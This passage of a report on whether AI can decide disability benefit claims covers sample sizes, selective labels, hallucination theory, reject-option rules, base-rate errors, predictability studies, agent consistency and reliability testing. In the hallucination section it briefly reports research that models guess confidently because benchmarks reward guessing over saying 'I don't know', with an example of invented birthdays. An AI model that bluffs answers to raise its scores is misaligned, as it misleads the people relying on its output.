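The agency has 160 training claims that involve the rare condition. By the same formula, a separate model for those claims could support one weight, or perhaps two. The agency will naturally use one model for everybody instead, but then each factor has the same weight for everybody. Being able to walk to the shops on most days might be strong evidence against an ordinary claim but almost no evidence against a claim from someone who loses her sight without warning. The model can learn this difference only if it has extra weights for people with the condition, which it has to estimate from the 160 claims. Riley and colleagues warned in 2019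 that the numbers required may rise substantially when an important category contains few events.

The problem won't show up in the overall accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of the 9,960 ordinary claims in the test data and wrong about all 40 that involve the rare condition, its overall accuracy is still 94.6%.

The agency should therefore look at the 40 on their own. Suppose a panel decides that ten of them should have been granted, and the model recognises eight of the ten. A success rate of 80% sounds respectable. But the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 49% to 94%. The model might miss half of the entitled claimants with this condition or about one in seventeen, and the test can't tell these apart. (How large a test set ought to be is a separate calculation.)

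Someone thought to count the claimants with the rare condition, but claimants also differ in age, language, type of work, whether they have a second illness, and whether a relative filled in the form. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 possible combinations, so 50,000 claims would give an average of about 49 for each, and many combinations would have none because people aren't spread evenly. No agency could check every combination, but it can choose the groups for whom a wrong refusal would be worst, or for whom the ordinary evidence is likely to mislead, and count their claims before it builds anything.

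### Defects that volume does not cure

The UK Government's older guide for choosing AI lists nine qualities of data to check, including sufficiency, accuracy, timeliness and representativeness. A sample-size formula addresses only sufficiency and assumes the data has the other qualities. Collecting more claims will not fix three common defects in the agency's data.

Training data has a defect that statisticians call selective labels when the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends the money. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same problem in their bail study, because they could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The benefit agency can check on people it pays, but it learns little about people it refuses unless they appeal.

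Suppose the agency refused 20,000 of the 50,000 claims, 2,000 of those claimants appealed, and 1,200 won. The agency knows that at least 1,200 refusals, or 6%, were wrong. It doesn't know how many of the 18,000 people who didn't appeal were also wrongly refused, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6%, if none were, to 96%, if all were. It is presumably far from both ends, but the agency can't work it out from these records. With ten times as many claims and the same appeal and success rates, the range would still be 6% to 96%.

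The agency can narrow the range by taking a random sample of refused claims and having experienced staff investigate them properly. It would learn more about wrongful refusals from a few hundred claims chosen this way than from another half a million ordinary records. Few courts would accept the equivalent for bail, which is releasing some defendants at random. A court can therefore rely only on cases where some judge was willing to release the defendant, and has no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail.

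Another defect is that the agency's labels are its officers' past decisions, including their mistakes. If tired officers refuse good claims at random, the model can largely average out these errors given enough claims. But if officers consistently misunderstand the rare condition, the model learns their error, and training it on more of their decisions only reinforces it.

Testing won't expose a consistent error if the test labels come from the same officers. Suppose officers wrongly refuse three in ten of the entitled claimants with the rare condition, always for the same reason. A model that copied them exactly would score 100% on the test and wrongly refuse the same three in ten. The agency needed a panel to decide who was entitled before it could calculate that eight out of ten entitled claimants were recognised. Correct labels for those 40 claims may therefore be more useful than thousands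 of additional records.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is now used on. A new treatment might let most people with a condition return to work, a change in the law might alter who qualifies, or a redesigned form might make claimants describe the same symptoms differently. Claimants' advisers may also learn which phrases improve a claim's chances with the software. Pate and colleagues describe overfitting as a problem in new data "from the same population", so the minimum of 1,700 claims applies only when there is no distribution shift.

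Shift can leave a large archive with far fewer relevant cases than its size suggests. If the agency gathered its 50,000 claims over ten years and the criteria changed two years ago, perhaps 10,000 claims were decided under the current rules, and about 40 of those involve the rare condition. The older claims still show how people describe their illnesses, but they can't show how the new criteria apply. Even once the agency has enough data, it has to keep collecting more because the world will keep changing.

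The three defects also make each other worse. If the model starts refusing most people with a certain condition, the agency stops learning how those people would have done with the benefit, and its future training data will contain the model's own refusals as labels. The agency would then find it very hard to notice a later improvement in treatment or a mistake in the original model.

### Facts that a language model has seen once

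Language models learn from a huge amount of text, but they can still have too little data about a particular fact because the text covers some facts far more than others. For example, Einstein's birthday appears in many places, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary.

Kalai and Vempala connected this unevenness to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine listing the medical condition in each of the agency's 50,000 claims and finding that 150 conditions appear exactly once. Turing's estimate is that about 150 in every 50,000 future claims, or 0.3%, will involve a condition the agency has never seen. Things seen once indicate how many things remain unseen. (The agency could really do this calculation, and it would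 learn roughly how often its software will meet something completely new.)

The same reasoning applies to language models when facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are, and nothing else in the text helps anyone work them out. A model trained to imitate the text will learn that people have birthdays and roughly how often they are mentioned. If it is calibrated, meaning here that it assigns plausible statements roughly the right overall probability, it will leave some probability for birthday statements that don't appear in its training data. Nearly all of those statements are false, and nothing in the data shows which are true. The model will therefore produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts missing from the data, which Turing's method estimates from the facts that appear there once.

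Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training. Their precise version, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

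The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears just once with an answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples, the term containing N lowers the guaranteed error rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% still guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a well-calibrated model. With 50,000 examples, the same term is about 45 points, and the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is therefore suited to huge bodies of text, and the agency can't apply it to its own claims.

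The theorem's assumptions limit it further. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, although the researchers expect real, imperfect text to make things worse. It also assumes that each question has only one correct answer apart from "I don't know", with only one way to write it. Most importantly, it assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to each other. *Innovation* (2026) describes a looser version of the earlier theorem, in which some unseen statements may be more likely to be true than others by up to a fixed factor. Medical facts often fit the strict assumption badly. For example, someone who knows how a rare disease damages the optic nerve can work out that it may cause sudden blindness, and a model might do so too. The theorem best fits facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as the date of a hospital admission, the reference number of a tribunal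 ruling or the number of recorded cases of a disease.

Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had just the initial training on text. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers train base models further, partly to reduce errors, but the researchers argue that hallucinations persist because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that doesn't.

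"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a May 2025 test in which researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also failed to give the correct title or year of his dissertation. These are anecdotes about models that developers have since replaced, and none of the chatbots searched the web. But they show that a model can give a specific and confident answer about something it doesn't know, which matters when a decision depends on that answer.

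The likely danger at the agency is a letter saying that the rare condition "does not usually affect vision". The UK Government's Playbook warns that language models are no substitute for professional advice in legal and medical areas, but a general warning doesn't help much with a particular disease. Common cancers and uncommon disorders are both specialist subjects, but a common cancer has a vast literature, while an uncommon disorder may have a dozen case reports. The agency should therefore ask how much has been written about the condition itself.

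Language may add to the shortage. If a claimant writes in a language that has little text online, the model might misread the one sentence about her eyesight, even if the disease is well described in English. Models can carry some knowledge from one language to another, so a misreading isn't certain, but good results on English letters would be only weak evidence that the model can read hers correctly.

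The agency could also score candidate models using the change to testing that Kalai and colleagues propose. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The agency could then pass every claim that the model answers with "I don't know" to an officer. Whether this protects people with the rare condition depends on whether the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong about them, and the agency can find that out only by testing the model on claims like theirs.

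### What can make up for missing data

The UK government told officials in *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2019) that AI generally could not perform well without a large quantity of relevant, high-quality data. This is partly out of date, because there are now several ways to build a useful model from a small dataset.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer factors, or to group the rare condition with other illnesses that come and go unpredictably. If 1,500 claims share that feature, the model may be able to learn that "most days" is a misleading question for all of them. Grouping works only if the illnesses are alike in the way that matters, which is for doctors to judge. Some statistical methods also shrink the weights automatically during training, but Dhiman and colleagues caution that these don't solve the problem, because a small dataset also gives an unreliable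 estimate of how much to shrink.

Pretraining lets a model learn general patterns from other data before it is trained on the agency's. A language model pretrained on medical textbooks doesn't need 1,700 claims to learn that blindness makes it dangerous to cross a road. The agency could then fine-tune the model by training it further on the agency's own records. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them, so more fine-tuning isn't always better. And no amount of pretraining on other data can teach a model how this agency's criteria apply to a condition the agency has hardly ever considered.

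TabPFN was pretrained on millions of artificial tables to learn how columns of data tend to be related. It can make predictions from a small new table immediately, without the usual training. For the 160 claims, it might well work better than a regression with 20 weights, because pretraining gives it sensible starting assumptions, which the regression lacks. But those assumptions come from tables in general. If this condition is an exception, the model can learn how it differs only from the 160 claims, and some of the exceptions may not appear in them at all.

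The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, describes retrieval as matching a query with an organisation's own data and adding the result to a language model's prompt. This is probably the best remedy for rare facts, since a model given the clinical guideline doesn't have to rely on its training for them. It helps only when a good document exists, the search finds it, and the model interprets it correctly. If the search instead finds the agency's past decisions on the condition, the model will receive the officers' old misunderstanding as if it were guidance. Retrieval also can't supply missing case data, such as a letter the clinic never sent.

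Synthetic data are artificial examples made to resemble real ones. UK government guidance suggests them for cases such as a fraud detector with few real frauds to learn from, and they can help to train a model on unusual combinations. The agency could turn its 160 claims into 16,000, well over 1,700, but it would learn nothing new about the condition. The formula assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence, and these would be variations on the same 160. As the guidance says, synthetic data contain the patterns that their makers built in "and no more". If none of the 160 claimants mentioned sudden blindness, none of the 16,000 artificial claims will either, unless a doctor supplies that information and the developers add it.

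All of these methods can improve the model, and some may improve it a great deal. If the model becomes good enough, the agency doesn't need thousands of training claims for the rare condition. But to find out whether it is good enough, the agency still needs recent, correctly labelled, real claims that the model has not seen. Synthetic test claims would only show that the model's answers match those of whoever wrote the claims. A supplier's results from another country's benefit system would be based on different criteria and forms. Medical researchers do test models on new groups of patients, but *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) notes that many of these studies are too small to give reliable answers.

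Methods that need little training data leave more real claims for testing. If a pretrained model can do without the 160 training claims, the agency could have its panel decide all 200 claims again and test the model on all of them. If a quarter should have been granted, as in the held-out sample, the test would include 50 entitled claimants instead of ten. A model that recognised 40 of the 50 would have the same 80% success rate, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

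## How accurate must an automated decision be, and can AI reach that?

A model that recognises 80% of the entitled claimants with the rare condition wrongly refuses the other 20%. To work out how accurate the software has to be, the agency needs to know how much harm a wrongful refusal does, how often officers make the same mistake, and what an officer's time costs.

### The break-even error rate

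Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the claimant £20,000, an officer's review costs £50, and officers get 1% of claims wrong. Assume for now that every error is a wrongful refusal. Over 10,000 claims, the officers' time costs £500,000 and their 100 errors cost claimants £2 million, a total of £2.5 million. Software that decides alone and costs almost nothing per claim is cheaper only if it makes fewer than 125 errors, which is an error rate below 1.25%.

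In general, automation is cheaper when:

(AI error rate − human error rate) × cost of an error < cost of human review

The software's error rate may therefore exceed the officers' by at most the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Here the limit is £50 divided by £20,000, or 0.25 percentage points. The table varies the cost of an error and keeps the other figures the same.

| Cost of one error | AI error rate must be below |
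|---|---|
| £200 | 26% |
| £2,000 | 3.5% |
| £20,000 | 1.25% |
| £2 million | 1.0025% |

As the stakes rise, the error rate allowed for the software gets closer to the officers' own, but it never falls below it. If officers got 10% of claims wrong, the software could get 10.25% wrong when each error costs £20,000. On this reasoning, even a decision about life and death requires a machine only about as good as the people it replaces. The officers' error rate therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation, and an agency may never have measured it.

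The sum also leaves out who bears the harm. On 10,000 claims, software with an error rate of 1.2% would save the agency £500,000 and wrongly refuse 20 more disabled people, who would lose £20,000 each. The savings exceed the combined loss of £400,000, so the formula favours automation, even though the agency keeps the savings. The agency can't easily compensate these people because it doesn't know which claims it wrongly refused. An agency that counted only its own budget would automate at almost any error rate, since each wrongful refusal also saves it a benefit payment.

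The sum also doesn't reflect that £20,000 means more to someone with no savings, or that a shared model may make its mistakes about the same people every time. Counting delay would strengthen the case for automation, because claimants who wait months for an officer also suffer, and the £50 doesn't include that. The sum also uses the error rates as if they were known, when the agency can only estimate them from tests.

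### Letting the software decide only when it is sure

The agency can let the software decide some claims and defer the rest to officers. The usual way to choose which claims to defer is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no answers. Let the penalty be 1 for an error and c for a deferral, and let p be the probability that the right answer is yes. The system should answer yes if p is above 1 − c, answer no if p is below c, and defer anything in between. If c is 0.2, it answers yes above 0.8 and no below 0.2.

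When the agency defers a claim, it pays £50 for the review and accepts a 1% chance of a £20,000 mistake. Deferral therefore costs £250 on average, which is 1.25% of the cost of a mistake. The software should decide a claim only if its chance of being wrong about that claim is below 1.25%. This is the same figure as before, but it now applies to each claim separately.

This can make a poor model useful. Suppose the software is wrong about 3% of claims overall, which is far too many for it to decide alone. On 80% of the claims, however, it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and on the other 20% it is wrong 13% of the time. For 10,000 claims, the results would be:

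| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 100 | £500,000 | £2.5 million |
| Software decides everything | 300 | None | £6 million |
| Software decides 8,000, officers 2,000 | 60 | £100,000 | £1.3 million |

Sharing the work between officers and software gives fewer errors than using either alone. The table's estimate is a little optimistic because it assumes that officers still err in only 1% of the claims that are hard for the software, many of which may also be hard for officers.

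The two kinds of error can also differ in cost. Suppose wrongly paying a claim costs the public £5,000, and officers make each kind of mistake 1% of the time. The software could then pay a claim if it estimated at least about a 95% chance that the claimant qualified, but refuse one only if it estimated at least about a 99.5% chance that she didn't. The cost of deferral can also vary between claims, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule that allows for this.

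All of this assumes the software's probabilities are right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of these methods, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as the agency's would be. A model trained mostly on ordinary claims might be 99.5% confident in its decisions about claimants with the rare condition and wrong in a fifth of them, and these claims would never reach an officer.

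### Why a 99% accurate test can accuse mostly honest people

Suppose the agency also screens 100,000 claims for fraud, and 500 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, or the share of claims that are fraudulent, is 0.5%. The screening test flags 99% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the honest ones (its specificity).

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
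| Flagged | 495 | 995 | 1,490 |
| Cleared | 5 | 98,505 | 98,510 |

The test classifies 99% of all claims correctly, but two-thirds of the people it flags are honest. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, so the 1% of honest claimants it wrongly flags outnumber the 99% of fraudulent ones it catches. If a fifth of all claims were fraudulent, 96% of the people it flagged would have committed fraud. A supplier's results from a place where fraud is common are therefore a poor guide to how many honest people the test would flag elsewhere.

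Overall accuracy is particularly misleading here. Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.5% of the claims, a higher accuracy than the test's, but it would catch no fraud. To catch 495 frauds and have 95% of its flags be right, the agency could flag only about 26 of the 99,500 honest claimants, which requires a specificity of about 99.97%.

The test is still useful for choosing which claims to investigate, since an investigator would have 1,490 files to read instead of 100,000. If a second check were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both checks would flag about 490 fraudulent and 10 honest claimants. Bank statements might provide such a check. A second model trained on the same old claims probably wouldn't, because it would tend to flag the same honest people.

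### Why some outcomes stay unpredictable

For many of the things agencies would like to forecast about people, nobody has come close to the 99% in that example.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used data from a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, contestants had 12,942 variables covering the child's birth to age nine, including income, health, test scores and teachers' reports. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether she had taken part in job training. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring.

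160 teams made valid submissions. The organisers scored them by R², which here compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for every family. (This is not the Cox-Snell R² used for sample sizes.) A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

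The organisers also built a simple regression from four variables an expert had picked. It did only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many others. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and every team made large errors about the same few families. Better methods probably would not have helped much.

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. To organise what they heard, they split a model's average squared error into two parts:

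E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything on record about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. E means an average, so E[Y|X] is the true average outcome among people with the same record. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which is how much people with identical records differ in their outcomes. A model has to give all of them the same prediction, so it can't remove this error. The last term is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people.

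The interviews show where irreducible error comes from. A boy whom the researchers call Charles went to school online, and the model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4. His reported average was 1.75, because that term he was taking his lessons in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. No data collected by the time he was nine could have revealed this. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but this didn't convey that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes called the police. Lola did better than predicted, possibly because a neighbour and relatives gave her help that the survey had not recorded.

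More data can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding facts reduces irreducible error, but the model then has to estimate more weights from the same number of people. A model with one weight for each of 1,000 variables and each pair of them has 500,500 weights. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts of people's lives from surveys to usually have low accuracy, with possible exceptions when the forecast covers a very short period or the outcome depends mostly on its own past value.

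Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling outcomes unpredictable, because error is irreducible only relative to the information available, and someone may later measure what is now missing. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is true randomness, so they think researchers should make only tentative claims about predictability. This is a good reason not to base a permanent ban on today's accuracy, but it doesn't help an agency that has to decide a case this week with the records it already has.

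More recent studies have tested many more outcomes and people. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same American families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes included the parents' marriage (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For the median outcome, these models added only 0.01 to the R² of a single-variable regression.

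The researchers point out that they were predicting six years ahead, while social services often look only weeks or months ahead, and that they had data on only 2,121 families. They also didn't try newer tools such as TabPFN. But they tested each model on families from the same cohort it was trained on, with outcomes measured at the same time, which made the task easier than predicting for next year's claimants.

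*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Contestants first used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group then used government registers that covered about 6 million. The best register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who didn't. Because only 15% of people had a child, just 55% of those the model predicted would have one did, which shows the base-rate problem in real data. Adding people beyond about 100,000 made little difference, so a lack of data can't explain these results. A fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than a standard method based on decision trees.

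Predictions from the small survey were at least as accurate as those from the registers, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. When tested on the same people, the best survey model made smaller errors than the best register model. Asking someone a relevant question can therefore improve a prediction more than official records on millions of other people. Benefit agencies can write to claimants to ask such questions.

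Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose intentions were fully known and who acted on them, so the only uncertainty came from conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. The simulation put the highest achievable score on the survey between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how often contraception fails. The best real model reached 0.76. Chance in reproduction therefore explains part of the shortfall from a perfect score, and the rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck.

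The models predicted all of these outcomes before they happened. The agency usually has to decide whether a claimant meets the criteria now, and a good medical report may settle that. The contests are more relevant to decisions that depend on a forecast, such as whether a parent will harm a child, whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a claimant will be well enough to work in two years.

### The case against deciding by prediction

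Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that agencies should normally not make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They call this practice predictive optimization, and one of their examples is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They say that vendors promote such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but that the same flaws recur across applications, are hard to fix with better technology, and cancel out the promised benefits. They would consider every such system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

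In their February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called these systems presumptively illegitimate. In the 2024 journal version, for which they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other items, they say instead that the problems cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". That claim is easier to test, because it means that the systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise.

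Another flaw, besides poor predictability, is that even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A model might rightly predict that a defendant will miss his court date, but if the reason is that he can't afford the bus, paying his fare would be better than jailing him. Lundberg and colleagues likewise advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether their decisions improve outcomes. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post presenting a working paper, also criticises the focus on isolated prediction tasks and proposes that developers think of such a system as an intervention. It accepts much of the criticism but suggests a milder remedy, which is to find out whether people are better off with the system than without it.

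Defenders of prediction also argue that people predict badly too, and that events a model can't foresee will also surprise a judge. The bail model that Kleinberg and colleagues tested only had to predict better than the judges. A weak prediction can also be good enough when mistakes do little harm. If an agency uses one to choose which families to offer an extra home visit, a false positive may at worst waste an afternoon. Yan and Rahal also worry that calling outcomes unpredictable may discourage policies that could one day prevent harm.

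The comparison with human judgment is convincing only when somebody has to make a forecast. A court must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, so it may as well use the best forecast available. But a benefit agency never has to accuse anyone of fraud based on a prediction, because it can check the person's bank records. When the agency has better evidence than a forecast, it doesn't matter whether people or machines forecast more accurately. Wang and colleagues' presumption therefore seems right for accusations and punishments, but too strict for offers of help.

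### Whether an agent gives the same answer twice

Language models have become much better at reading a file and checking it against criteria, which is a different task from forecasting. The agency would also want the same claim to get the same answer every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents were given 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

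Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Over two years of releases, the agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Their inconsistency weakens one argument for automation, that the outcome of a claim would no longer depend on which official handles it. A conventional predictive model gives the same form the same score every time, but an agent might refuse a claim on Monday and grant an identical one on Tuesday. The researchers saw inconsistent results even after turning off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it.

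A consistent agent can still be inaccurate. An agent that wrongly refuses a claimant every time would score a perfect 1 for consistency. The agency could use inconsistency to catch some errors by running each claim five times and sending any with mixed results to an officer, but this would miss errors that an agent makes every time.

Many of the agents also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, for example by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A benefit agency should take this seriously, because two people with the same illness will rarely describe it in the same words.

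Chow's rule depends on how well an agent's confidence tracks its errors. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of claims and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, and the agency still can't tell which fifth to pass to an officer. Deferral also requires the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had generally improved in customer service but not on the general tasks, where some of the most recent models were worse.

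The newest agents also broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a worrying weakness in software that might pay benefits. The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. For comparison, they cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

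These tests don't show how well an agent would decide benefit claims. They used only two collections of tasks, one of them very small, with one agent setup for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. They are good evidence that success rates alone are not enough, but weaker evidence about how any particular agency's system would behave.

A similar problem affects the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also estimates the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is considerably shorter. Both success rates are far below the 98.75% that the agency needs. Suppose a model had a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Extending the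 S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results would give a 98.75% horizon of just under four minutes. The exact figure is unreliable because it lies far beyond what the two horizons can support, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. But a model that completes ten-hour tasks half of the time can still be dependable only on very short ones.

### What a better model would fix

If the agency tests a system and finds it too inaccurate, the agency has to decide whether to try again with next year's model. The decision depends on why the system made its mistakes, and in particular on whether a better reader could have got the answer right from the same file.

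| Task | What limits accuracy | Would a newer model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant sentence in a long medical report | The model's ability | Probably |
| Apply the criteria to a complete file | The model's ability, and whether past decisions were correct | Often |
| Decide a claim when the clinic's letter is missing | The case data | Not until someone gets the letter |
| Predict whether a claimant will be working in three years | Events that haven't happened yet | Probably only a little |
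| Decide whether hardship justifies writing off a debt | Disagreement about the right answer | No |

Test results for the first two tasks go out of date quickly. If an agency rejected a model in 2024 for misreading medical reports, it should test the models of late 2026 before repeating the objection, because the old result is almost no evidence about them. It should also test each quality separately, because Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration had improved far more than consistency.

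Results about forecasts go out of date more slowly. The Dutch contest took place in 2024, and a current language model might do somewhat better with the same records. But the contestants reached similar scores with very different methods, and a newer model still can't use facts that nobody has recorded. The simulation also suggests that chance would prevent perfect prediction even if everyone's intentions were known.

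## How much testing would show that an AI system is accurate enough?

The agency needs to know how well a model will do on future claims, but a test only measures its performance on the claims tested. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, and statisticians have a quick way to calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model decides n independent test claims and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of getting 20 claims in a row right, so a perfect score on 20 doesn't rule out that error rate. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would make the perfect score less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound on the error rate is called the rule of three.

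The agency would therefore need about 30,000 test cases without an error to show an error rate below one in 10,000. It would need 240 to show a rate below 1.25%, the break-even figure for software that decides alone. It has only 200 claims that involve the rare condition. Even if it kept all of them for testing and the model got every one right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%, which is still too high.

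The agency can't test the model on claims it used for training, so if it trains the model on 160 of those claims, a perfect score on the other 40 gives a bound of 7.5%. New claims also arrive slowly. If the agency sees 20 a year and only the 40 from the last two years fall under the current criteria, it will have to wait another ten years to reach 240.

All of this assumes a perfect score. A few errors raise the number of claims considerably.

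| Errors in the test | Claims needed to show an error rate below 1.25% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 |
| 1 | 380 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 840 |
| 10 | 1,360 |

A model with a true error rate of 1% is good enough, but it has only a 9% chance of making no errors on 240 claims. The agency would need to test the model on about 4,300 claims to have a 50% chance of showing that its error rate is below 1.25%.

The bound for wrongful refusals is looser still, because only entitled claimants can be wrongly refused. If 50 of the 200 claimants were entitled and the model approved them all, it might still wrongly refuse up to 6% of entitled claimants.

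Ordinary claims are much easier to test because the test data has about 10,000 of them. Even if it got 100 of them wrong, the agency could still show that the model's error rate on ordinary claims is below 1.2%.

### Software that must almost never fail

An error rate of 1.25% would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

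In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is poor evidence of the failure rate.

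Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

One way engineers have tried to get around this is to find and fix faults until few remain, but the common faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing a handful of bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to meet the aviation target, and the last of those bugs alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

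A developer's good record adds less assurance than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short.

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for software that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Benefit software also receives inputs rarely, in the sense that a claimant may apply once in several years. But they add that testers must also establish whether each answer was right. The model can process 30,000 claims overnight, but checking its answers at £50 a review would cost £1.5 million, assuming the agency had 30,000 suitable claims.

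The results don't rule out measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Testing becomes impractical when the permitted error rate is tiny, as in aviation, or when relevant cases are scarce, as with the rare condition.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

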